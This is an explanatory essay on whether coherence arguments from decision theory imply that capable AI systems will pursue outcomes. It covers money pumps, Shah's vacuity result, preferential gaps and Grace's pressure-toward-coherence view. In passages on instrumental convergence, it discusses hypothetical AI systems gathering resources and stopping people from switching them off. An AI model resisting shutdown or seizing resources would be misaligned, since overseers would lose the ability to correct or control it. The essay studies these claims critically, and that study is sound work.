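# Does pressure toward coherent preferences push AI systems toward pursuing outcomes?

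## What do coherence arguments say, and what were they meant to show about AI?

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of how agents choose under uncertainty. If an agent's preferences conflict, someone can make it a series of offers, each of which it will accept, that leave it with less than it had at the start. A coherent agent, whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, avoids this kind of loss, and its choices look like attempts to get the highest average score on a single scale of value.

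Economists and philosophers have mostly used these arguments to ask how a rational person ought to choose. Since about 2007, researchers worried about AI safety have used them to make predictions. They reasoned that a machine far more capable than people would not leave itself open to needless losses, so it would be coherent, and they could predict something about its behavior before anyone built it. Some also expected that such a machine would steer the world toward outcomes of its own and gather power on the way. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether coherence gives any support to that further expectation.

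### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

In the sense that matters for prediction, an agent prefers A to B if it would take A when it could have either. The agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the example of leaving an umbrella at home, which might carry a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet.

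A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an act a is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each state of the world s is:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · U(outcome of a in s)

Suppose the chance of rain is 80%, and the agent assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 7 to staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Carrying it has an expected utility of 7, so the agent carries it. Utility isn't measured in money because agents also care about other things.

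In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved when such a scale exists. There is a utility function whose expected value an agent's choices maximize exactly when its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness. For any two lotteries A and B, the agent likes A at least as well as B, or B at least as well as A, or both. Faced with an apple and a banana, it prefers one of them or is indifferent, and never finds the two impossible to compare.
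- Transitivity. If it likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, then it likes A at least as well as C. An agent that ranks apples above bananas and bananas above cherries ranks apples above cherries.
- Continuity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse. An agent that ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above nothing will give up a sure banana for a good enough chance of an apple, and will keep the banana if the chance is poor.
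- Independence. If it prefers A to B, it still prefers A to B when there is a fixed chance of getting some third thing C instead. An agent that prefers apples to bananas also prefers a coin flip between an apple and a cherry to a coin flip between a banana and a cherry.

The theorem describes an agent's choices and leaves open what goes on inside the agent. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, would leave the same choices ranked highest. Bales separates two things people might mean when they predict that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. The system might hold an explicit utility function and calculate expected utilities from it, or it might only act as if it did. The second, weaker reading is enough for forecasting behaviour, and most of the debate concerns that reading.

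### The money pump

The usual reason given for expecting an agent to satisfy the axioms is that an agent that violates them can be caught in a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it had at the start.

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay one cent for the better fruit. It starts with an apple. A trader offers a cherry for the apple and one cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers cherries to apples. The trader then offers a banana for the cherry and one cent, and finally an apple for the banana and one cent. The agent accepts both trades, so it now holds the apple it began with and is three cents poorer. Since its preferences have not changed, the trader can repeat the cycle, taking three cents each time, until the agent runs out of money.

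No utility function fits this agent, because the function would have to assign the apple a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple. Any consistent ranking of the three fruits would prevent the money pump, and the argument gives no reason to favour one over another.

### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought this reasoning into the discussion of AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a system with a harmless goal might still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone deliberately counteracts them. He also argued that goal-seeking systems would model their own workings and improve themselves, and that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them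 as utility functions.

His conference talk on the paper, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), explains why an AI would be expected to clarify its goals. A chess program has one simple goal. If it also has to play checkers, then each time it acts it must choose which game to play and how to weigh the two. A utility function settles such conflicts in advance.

From there, Omohundro argued that systems would protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, which are the drives that worry people. The general idea, now called instrumental convergence, is that many different final goals (things an agent pursues for their own sake) give reason to pursue the same instrumental goals (things it pursues only as means). A system whose goal is to win at chess and one whose goal is to cure a disease can both benefit from more computing power, and neither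 is likely to succeed if someone switches it off.

Omohundro was writing about systems that already seek goals. In his argument, such systems become coherent and then develop the later drives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the fullest popular statement of the case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the explanatory website Arbital. He asks why anyone should expect an AI system to conform to a formalism popular in textbooks. He answers that an agent that departs from it follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would do strictly better by the agent's own standards. He illustrates this with a pizza version of the fruit pump and with an example he credits to Omohundro, in which someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and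 so keeps taking taxis from one city to the next.

The essay then extends the reasoning to cases where the agent's choices don't go in a circle. Robert, a hospital administrator, has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as he can. If he buys a liver transplant that saves one person for $1,000,000 and turns down a dialysis machine that saves three for $100,000, he could save more people with the same money. If no such improvement is possible, an observer can describe his purchases as trading dollars for lives at one consistent price, except where an option costs more than what is left in his budget. This is true even if Robert finds it obscene to put a price on a life and has never thought of the number.

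Coherence arguments also apply to probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in return for one apple now. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts, even though it will get back only 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands.

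For independence, Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million utility 1 and $5 million utility v. The first preference requires 1 > 0.9v. The second requires 0.45v > 0.5, or 0.9v > 1, so no value of v satisfies both.

The corresponding pump uses a switch with two positions, A for the certain $1 million and B for the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. Someone will then flip a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it gets whatever the switch selects. Before the flip, the agent faces a 50% chance of $1 million with A or a 45% chance of $5 million with B, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million,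 so the agent pays another penny to move the switch back to A and is two cents poorer with the switch where it started.

Yudkowsky calls these demonstrations intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and for the real mathematics he points to the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald. He also says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very capable AI may fall short of it. But he expects that people would be unable to catch such an AI wasting its resources, and that it would look to them at least approximately like an expected utility maximizer.

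### The strong version, and whether anyone held it

Put together, the steps can seem to lead from intelligence all the way to catastrophe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and the best-known critic of that inference, described the version he "used to hear" in a comment under Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). In paraphrase it runs:

1. People will build superintelligent agents.
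2. A superintelligent agent follows the principles of rationality, so it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
3. Therefore one can model it as an expected utility maximizer.
4. Therefore it pursues convergent instrumental goals, and it kills everyone.

The weak step is from the third line to the fourth. The axioms constrain how preferences fit together, but they contain nothing about resources, survival or the future. To get to the last line, we also need to assume a particular kind of agent. Grace calls it "goal-directed", which she defines as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". People use that term loosely, so a narrower one is useful. An agent is outcome-seeking if it chooses its actions, across varied circumstances, because they bring about favoured later states of the world. A courier who takes another road when the usual one is closed is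 outcome-seeking about delivering the parcel. A soldier on parade who takes the same forty steps whether or not anyone is watching may have coherent preferences about how to march, but he doesn't take those steps to bring about a later state of the world.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, doubts that Yudkowsky held the strong version. She reads him as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, then it must be an expected utility maximizer, and so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it. She agrees with Shah that the theorems do not by themselves imply goal-directedness, but she thinks Shah was refuting a claim that the works he cited did not make.

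The essay mostly supports her view. Each of its examples begins with somebody who already wants something. Yudkowsky stipulates that Robert cares only about saving lives, and adds that pure logic could not prove that Robert must. He concedes in a footnote that the pizza argument assumes a buyer who would rather have more money than less. He also writes that the theorem does not determine which things to value or how much. Bales, who reconstructs the argument to criticize it, notes that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than the reconstruction.

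Still, Shah was partly complaining about what audiences took away, and he has a point there. He cites a talk that gives the impression that the four steps work. The speaker does mention that the AI is programmed to have "objects of concern", which assumes that it has goals, but this is easy to miss. Grace replied that she had always taken coherence arguments to start with an agent that has goals at least weakly. People probably half-believed the strong version after hearing the careful version quickly.

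### Is there a theorem at all?

Another objection concerns the second step. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) reviewed the results people usually cite and found that none of them shows that an agent which does not maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which the argument needs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to a utility function and contains nothing about losses. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from a lack of "vulnerabilities" and overlooked completeness.

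Completeness is a more substantial assumption than it looks. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If they had been indifferent, the dollar would have made them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap has no utility function. The agent could be money-pumped, losing a dollar by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album and then the album for the egg alone. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades. It can follow a policy of never taking an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg with the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone. Thornley argues that, for an agent that can foresee the offers and reason about them, this policy blocks every money pump against incomplete preferences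 and never requires a choice that goes against a preference.

Most replies to the post were about its title. Several readers thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They used the term for any result of the form "if an agent avoids this kind of self-defeating behaviour, it has that kind of consistency", and many such results exist. One compared the title to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Thornley answered that people may use the words as they like, but that theorems in the looser sense do not establish the argument's conclusion. He seems to be right about the logic, but this does not settle whether capable machines will have preferential gaps. One critic reasonably asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system that has them and does not look foolish.

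Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model behaviour. He objects instead to the argument for continuity, because he knows of no money pump that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates it. Such an agent might refuse to accept any risk of some bad outcome, however small. It would then pay a penny to escape a 10% risk, and also a penny to escape a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. That is peculiar, but the agent is never certain to end up worse off.

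Even if all these gaps can be closed and capable AI systems do come to satisfy the four axioms, Shah's objection still applies, because it concerns what coherence implies rather than how an agent becomes coherent.

### Two claims to keep apart

The strong version of the argument treats two claims as one, though each needs its own support. The first is that a capable AI system will care about outcomes. The second is that a system that cares about outcomes is dangerous.

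Instrumental convergence bears on the claim about danger. It has considerable support, since most projects go better with more resources and no interference, and there are theorems about how common power-seeking is among certain kinds of utility functions. But how much an agent would gain from taking control depends on what it wants, how far ahead it looks, and what means it has. An agent that wants only to keep a lamp lit for the next minute, for example, would have little use for more resources.

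The claim about caring needs support beyond the axioms. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes, crediting Shah, that coherence excludes no behaviour, because a utility function can rank whatever an agent does above everything else it might have done. Shah thinks, on balance, that a superintelligent system probably would care about things. But in the comment under Grace's post he called this far from obvious, and thought it would depend on how people built the system. A superintelligent expert system, assembled from stored knowledge and rules for applying it, might not care about anything. In 2021 he found it "at best questionable" whether GPT-3, then a leading language model, cared about anything.

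## Can every behaviour be described as maximizing some utility function?

Every behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function if the function can rank histories, meaning full sequences of an agent's observations and actions. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) proves this in a few lines. This result is the core of the vacuity objection, which is that a description fitting every possible agent gives no information about any particular one. We therefore can't predict anything from the claim that an AI will maximize expected utility unless we also know what its utility function is about.

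### The construction

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after any history. Take any policy at all, and define the utility of taking action a after history h as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The utility of a whole run is the sum of the utilities of its steps. The policy gets a utility of 1 at every step, and no action gives more than 1, so no other policy can have a higher total over a fixed number of steps.

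Suppose a robot arm acts twice, and each time it can twitch or keep still. Its policy is to twitch first and then to do the opposite of whatever it did before. There are four ways the run could go:

| First action | Second action | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| twitch | keep still | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| twitch | twitch | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| keep still | twitch | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| keep still | keep still | 0 + 0 = 0 |

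The arm twitches and then keeps still, which scores 2, and any other behaviour would score less. We could write the same kind of function for an arm that did anything else. The policy scores 1 at each step whatever the arm observes, so it has the highest expected utility even if the arm's surroundings are random.

Shah cited an earlier paper that contains this construction. One of its co-authors then pointed out a flaw in Shah's version, which appears when the agent's actions affect how long the run lasts. Suppose a program can quit a game at once or play on for two more moves. Its policy is to quit, but if it were still playing, it would move left both times. Quitting earns 1 and ends the run. Playing on earns 0 at the first step and 1 for each move to the left, for a total of 2. The function meant to fit a program that quits would therefore favour playing on.

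The co-author fixes this by setting utility to 0 for every step after the first departure. Playing on then scores 0 + 0 + 0, while quitting still scores 1. For the robot arm, keeping still and then twitching now scores 0 instead of 1, and the arm's actual behaviour still scores highest. Shah accepted the point and explained that he had assumed a run that never ends.

The repair has a small drawback. Once the agent has departed from its policy, every action earns 0, so the function no longer scores the agent's actual next action above the others. Scoring each action 0 if it matches the policy and −1 if it doesn't avoids this. Quitting then earns 0, playing on and moving left twice earns −1, and each move to the right loses another point. So the general result still holds, including for what an agent would do after it departs from its policy.

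### The twitching robot

A function like this seems to have little to do with wanting anything. Shah illustrates this with three agents: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a table listing a randomly chosen action for every possible history. All three maximize expected utility for some function, and nobody can exploit them, but none of them is outcome-seeking. It is hard to say what exploiting the robot would mean, since it doesn't seem to have preferences that a trader could use against it.

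The twitching robot is different from a robot whose goal is to twitch as much as possible. A robot with that goal would have reason to guard its power supply, collect spare parts and stop people from switching it off, and Shah agrees that a superintelligent version would be a threat. His robot is more like a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks down, it stops twitching and does nothing about it. The utility function that fits its behaviour gives the highest score to breaking down at that moment, because that is what happened.

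Shah argues that the point applies to superintelligent agents, which the worry was always about, as well as to stupid ones like these. The robot could contain a system that predicts the future very accurately and knows how to bring about many different outcomes, but whose predictions have no effect on what the robot does. This machine is contrived, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what follows from intelligence alone. If intelligence is defined to include having goals, Shah would say that we may not want to build machines that are intelligent in that sense, since other kinds might be just as useful.

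The co-author who corrected the construction also pointed out that the agent's random table would be larger than the physical universe. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^100 sequences of observations after a hundred steps, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. Shah granted that physical limits rule out many strange policies, but a robot that twitches at random is easy to build.

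He concludes only that we can't infer that an agent has goals from its intelligence alone. He fully agrees that nobody would build the agents in his examples, but that is a fact about what people want from machines. He treats the argument that people will build goal-directed AI as a separate one, which coherence theorems do nothing to support. He also expects that an AI that explicitly represents a utility function and maximizes it would be goal-directed most of the time. A function that a system can represent explicitly has to be fairly simple, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goals. So his objection applies to the claim that a capable AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, but much less to the claim that an AI that actually calculates expected utility will have goals.

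The same reasoning applies to the common warning that a superintelligent AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. That error results only in a sore toe. The warning makes sense for functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care about their experiences being real. Such functions are a small, special group, and we need some reason to expect an AI to have one. Grace thinks that pressure toward coherence itself supplies part of the reason, which can be true even if coherence doesn't logically imply such a function.

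Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed something. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he asks how we would predict the twitching robot. We could write a short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly. We could also write a program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and selects the movement that scores highest on a function that gives 1 to whatever the robot's actual twitches cause and 0 to everything else. The longer program would predict no better. A chess program is different, because the easiest way to guess its next move is to think about what we would do if we were trying to win. On Fernandez's account, a system seems goal-directed to someone when their best way of predicting it is to treat it as an expected utility maximizer.

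This explains why the robot's utility function feels like cheating. We can write the function down only once we know what the robot will do, so it can't help us predict that. But the account has problems as a test for danger. Shah replied that many people without technical training have no better way to model a laptop than as pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another commenter noted that we would have to work out how a proposed AI would behave to check whether its design fits the account, and by then we could check directly whether it deceives anyone. Fernandez believes that most systems more intelligent than us will be best modelled as expected utility maximizers, or something close, but he left the argument for that claim, which the debate needs, to another occasion.

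### Maurice stays at home

Philosophers had already run into this problem when thinking about people. John Broome discussed it in his book *Weighing Goods* in 1991, using a case that Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome. He would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But offered a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. Writing H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences go in a circle:

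H > R > M > H

Maurice has an explanation. If he stays at home when he could have gone up a mountain, he looks like a coward, and if he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome, he doesn't. So for him there are two ways of staying at home. Let H_r be staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and H_m staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. Then his preferences form an ordinary ranking:

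H_r > R > M > H_m

Philosophers call this individuating outcomes more finely, and it is often sensible. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who picks a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and then, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. The guest's choices make sense because taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving the host an orange.

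But if Maurice may divide outcomes this way, anyone may, for any reason or none. We could then remove every apparent cycle by dividing outcomes further, and transitivity would rule out nothing. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. Shah's function also divides outcomes, but as finely as possible, treating each complete history as a separate outcome.

Broome thought we could avoid emptiness only by putting some limit on preferences themselves. One way is to count two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Another is to let people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but hold that rationality requires indifference when the difference doesn't justify a preference. On this second approach, H_r and H_m are different outcomes, but Maurice has to value them equally unless the charge of cowardice is a good reason not to. If he must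 be indifferent, his preferences are cyclic again and he is irrational.

Broome aimed this argument at a view associated with David Hume, that no single preference is irrational, however odd, and only sets of conflicting preferences can be. Someone who holds this view can't accept a rule requiring indifference, because the rule would make some single preferences irrational. Broome concluded that they must either accept every pattern of preferences as rational or give up the view.

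In *Rational preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier hoped to show that decision theory could serve as a theory of practical rationality. He thought it must largely do so if followers of Hume are right. He accepted that someone's choices alone can never prove that their preferences are intransitive. If a woman turns down Y on one occasion and picks Y on another, the two Ys differ at least in when she could have had them, so they can be treated as different options. Shah later recommended the paper as a more thorough version of his own argument.

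Dreier would resolve this by asking Maurice whether he cares that home was the alternative to the mountains. Maurice's preferences are rational if he does, but not if he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and doesn't care about the difference. To make this more exact, Dreier has Maurice consider a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative was Rome. If he would pick home, this supports Maurice's claim that staying at home is a different option depending on the alternative.

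Mamou doubts that the test works. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She has no special feeling about turning down mountains, so she would fail the test, yet her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. Somebody could also pass the test because of a preference unrelated to the cycle. Mamou thinks standard decision theory assumes the options are described in a way that captures everything the agent cares about, and gives no way to judge whether that description is good.

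Both solutions have limits when used to predict an AI. Broome's rule depends on what it is reasonable to care about, but an AI might care about something else. The axioms don't imply that an AI will be indifferent to the order of its own movements, so anyone who expects this is making an assumption about its values. Dreier's test needs evidence beyond behaviour, either an honest answer from the AI or an examination of its internals.

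### What lotteries and hypothetical choices add

The robot arm's table contains no probabilities, but most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries. The axioms may therefore constrain behaviour more when chance is involved.

The coherence axioms restrict how an agent can choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Describing an agent's choices between every pair takes 45 entries, but if the agent is transitive, a ranked list of the ten is enough (ties aside). There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, so no list of choices could cover them all. But if the agent also satisfies independence and continuity, ten numbers, one utility for each outcome, are enough to determine every choice. Most ways of choosing among the lotteries don't fit any set of ten numbers.

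But the restriction doesn't limit which ten numbers the agent has, and Shah argued that it can't be what makes AI dangerous. Someone who fears a superintelligent AI would presumably fear it just as much in a world without chance, where the AI knew exactly what each action would lead to. In that world the axioms require little more than transitivity, which doesn't imply that an AI will take over the world.

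Even the restriction on lotteries disappears if we divide the outcomes finely enough. In the Allais paradox, people usually prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function over amounts of money fits both preferences, but a utility function can fit them if it gives a lower value to ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million. For example, that outcome could have a utility of −1, ordinary nothing 0, $1 million 1 and $5 million 1.2. The certain million is then worth 1, more than the 90% chance of $5 million, which is worth 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.98. The 45% chance of $5 million is worth 0.54, more than the 50% chance of $1 million, which is worth 0.5.

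A reviewer of Shah's post thought it misleading to say that all behaviour maximizes expected utility, because we can often find out what a system would do in situations it never encounters. Shah conceded that the claim is no longer vacuous when we have this kind of knowledge.

How much this helps depends on which situations we consider. Shah's policy already specifies what the agent would do after every possible history, and his utility function fits all of it if matching the policy scores 0 and departing from it scores −1. To find choices that no utility function fits, we have to keep the outcomes the same while changing the alternatives. Let x, y and z be three complete histories. If the agent would choose x over y, y over z and z over x, no utility function over histories fits its choices. But the agent observes which alternatives it is offered. If we count the offer as part of the history,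 there are six outcomes instead of three (x when y was the alternative, x when z was the alternative, and so on), and the cycle disappears just as Maurice's did.

So these tests work only to the extent that we can say which differences don't matter to the agent. An agent could pass all of them and still rank histories full of twitching above all others. The tests also require a particular system to examine, whereas the argument Shah was attacking assumes only that some future system will be intelligent.

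### Going round in circles

Most forecasts about AI concern observable behaviour. Yudkowsky, for example, predicted that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent to us. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) tried to work out what that would mean. He pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment. These preferences cover a set of outcomes of which only one can happen, so most of them are about choices the agent never makes. We therefore need a new definition to call a series of actions coherent.

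Ngo considered two definitions of an outcome. If outcomes are world states, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment, a coherent agent gives each state a fixed value and always takes the action with the highest expected total value from then on. If outcomes are trajectories, meaning whole courses of events from the beginning of the universe to the end, a coherent agent's next action can depend on its past in any way.

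Ngo considers utility functions over world states and over trajectories, using a version of Yudkowsky's taxi example in which a traveller pays $50 for each leg of a round trip from San Francisco. If the traveller's utility function is over world states, the trip is incoherent, because the traveller could have stayed in San Francisco for free. If it is over trajectories, the traveller may simply like making round trips, and no series of choices could ever count as incoherent. Yudkowsky meant the trip to show incoherence, so he can't have had trajectories in mind. But no coherence theorem requires an agent's utility function to be over states, and Ngo knew of no compelling argument that a highly capable agent's would be.

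He also thought the definition in terms of states excludes some reasonable aims. Suppose you want to write a book so good that at least one person reads it every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world could show whether you had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

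Another difficulty is that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. When they get back to San Francisco, they are a little older and remember the trip. If we count those differences, every choice is between new outcomes, and no behaviour counts as inconsistent even under this definition. In everyday life we ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call them inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing one and no axiom forbids an agent from caring a great deal about that memory.

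Ngo later added two more ways to describe behaviour as maximizing expected utility. An agent that is indifferent between all states maximizes expected utility whatever it does. We can also describe almost any action this way by supposing that the agent had strange enough beliefs. For example, the traveller may have been sure each time that a fortune was waiting in the next city.

He concluded that the prediction could only survive in a weakened form, in which agents will appear coherent about the features of the world that people consider important, excluding those that extend over time. But the theorems don't support a claim about what people consider important, so he preferred to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He has since written that he is no longer confident his two definitions are useful, though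 he stands by the overall argument.

Ngo's conclusion goes a bit further than his argument supports. One commenter suggested treating two trajectories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world, such as evolution or the training of an AI, is likely to distinguish between them. No such process is likely to distinguish between random sequences of twitches, so they would all count as the same outcome, and no utility function could rank the robot's actual sequence above the others. Coherence would then rule out some behaviour after all. Ngo replied that if we are going to rely on facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments don't help very much. He's right that our predictions would depend mostly on those facts. Still, if we know that training has made a system care only about money and where it ends up, coherence gives us a reason to expect that it won't keep paying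 for round trips.

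## Does pressure toward coherence still make goal pursuit more likely?

Grace accepts Shah's proof that a utility function over histories can fit any behaviour, but she thinks it has much less bearing on future AI than people have assumed. Coherence could make some kinds of behaviour far more likely even if it rules none out. An agent whose behaviour fits some utility function could still have conflicting preferences, which would give it a reason to change. She guesses that pressure toward coherence is also pressure toward goal-directed behaviour, though she can't say how strong it is.

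### Likely and possible

Shah's proof shows only that coherence never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero, which Grace calls "hardly saying anything". Coherence could still make goal pursuit more likely, just as learning that somebody owns a car makes it more likely that they drive to work, even though they might still walk.

That leaves open whether coherence changes the probabilities at all, which depends on the utility functions we expect. Suppose a robot could act out any of a million histories, and we make its utility function by giving each history a random number. Each history has a one in a million chance of getting the highest number, so learning that the robot is coherent doesn't help us predict what it will do. It would help only if some utility functions were more likely than others. Grace thinks they are, because an agent has preferences before it becomes coherent,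 and these affect which utility function it ends up with.

### Conflict inside an agent

She asks us to imagine two couples, each sitting in a car in a driveway. One couple is happy sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the car leave for the other's destination. Someone watching from the street could describe both couples as wanting to stay put, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

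Grace thinks a single agent can be like the second car, because the physical mechanisms that produce its behaviour can pull against each other. A robot that twitches because it has urges toward several different results might eventually sort them out and stop twitching.

Her more realistic example is a program called Assistant-Bot, which buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 a week, which adds morning classes. Next it accepts a discount of $1 a week that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, and can't go to the morning classes.

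An observer could explain all this without any conflict by supposing that Assistant-Bot likes agreeing to things, or prefers talking to the gym's sales program to ending the conversation. But suppose instead that it wants the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one offer to the next. It treated the morning classes as worth more than $2 a week when it accepted the upgrade, and less than $1 when it accepted the discount. If it settled on $3, it would take the upgrade and refuse the discount, and if it settled on 50 cents, it would refuse the upgrade. Either value would stop it from paying for nothing, so it has a reason to settle on one, since it wants the user to have more money.

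### How the pressure acts

Coherence arguments can't change an agent by themselves, but Grace describes three ways the incentives behind them might. An agent might revise its own conflicting preferences into a consistent set. The people or processes that produce an agent might make it more coherent, by design or by selecting for success. And coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. Grace works out only the first. She expects the others to be similar, but says she hasn't thought them through.

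Selection can work on things that understand nothing about themselves. *Agency and Coherence* describes a population of replicators, each with a random set of reflexes for changing its surroundings. Most of these sets are incoherent, and some replicators will turn one situation into another, then into a third, and eventually back into the first. If each change uses energy, these replicators will have less left for copying themselves and should become rarer over many generations.

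Reflective consolidation is more demanding. AI Impacts lists four conditions that an agent would have to meet, roughly:

- It can detect the conflict, which may be hard if the conflict is a logical relation among all of its preferences.
- It faces a large enough chance of loss to make the problem a priority.
- It takes the loss as a reason to become coherent. Assistant-Bot might instead conclude that losing a dollar is good, since each of the deals that led to it was good.
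- It can alter its own preferences.

These conditions concern self-knowledge and the ability to change oneself. An AI could know a great deal about the world, including everything about gyms, without having either.

People meet the conditions to some extent but are still incoherent. Grace points out that they continue to make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She is cautious about inferring much from this, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long, and because humans may also have faced pressure toward incoherence, for example if hypocrisy is useful to social animals. AI Impacts allows that the pressure toward coherence may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

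### Red balls and blue balls

Even a strong push toward coherence might not make an agent more outcome-seeking. Grace argues that it would, using the example of a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. The creature could buy a red ball for fifteen blue balls and sell it for ten, losing five. If it corrects this, she thinks it will probably settle on one price, such as twelve, and is much less likely to start wanting red squares, a ride on a dolphin, or one particular sequence of red and blue trades.

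Her first hypothesis is that reformed agents will resemble what they were before, but with less conflict. She also thinks that coherent strategies waste less. Two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different places will get less far than either would alone. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities will spend much of its effort starting and cancelling projects, even if none of the three tries to undermine the others.

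Together, these suggest that a typical agent will become more goal-directed as it becomes more coherent. The creature that prices red balls at twelve still trades balls, but with fewer losses. If reform had instead made it long for dolphins in a world without any, it might have become more coherent but less effective. Grace adds that reform will rarely produce anything like the twitching robot. AI systems with preferences will probably start by caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and come to pursue them more effectively.

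These are hypotheses, and Grace says the subject is too big for her to investigate properly in one post. I'd trust the claim about waste most, because it is hard to see how working against yourself could help you get what you want. The claim that reformed agents resemble their former selves is also plausible, but it means that reform preserves whatever the agent cared about before. For example, an assistant torn between politeness and honesty might resolve the conflict by always being honest, which would make its conduct more consistent without making it want any particular later state of the world.

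The ball example also overlooks the possibility that the creature has one of Thornley's preferential gaps. A creature that prefers more blue balls to fewer can't be truly indifferent at both ten and fifteen. If it has a preferential gap instead, Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps would protect it. After giving up fifteen blue balls, it would refuse to end up with ten, and it would never need to settle on twelve.

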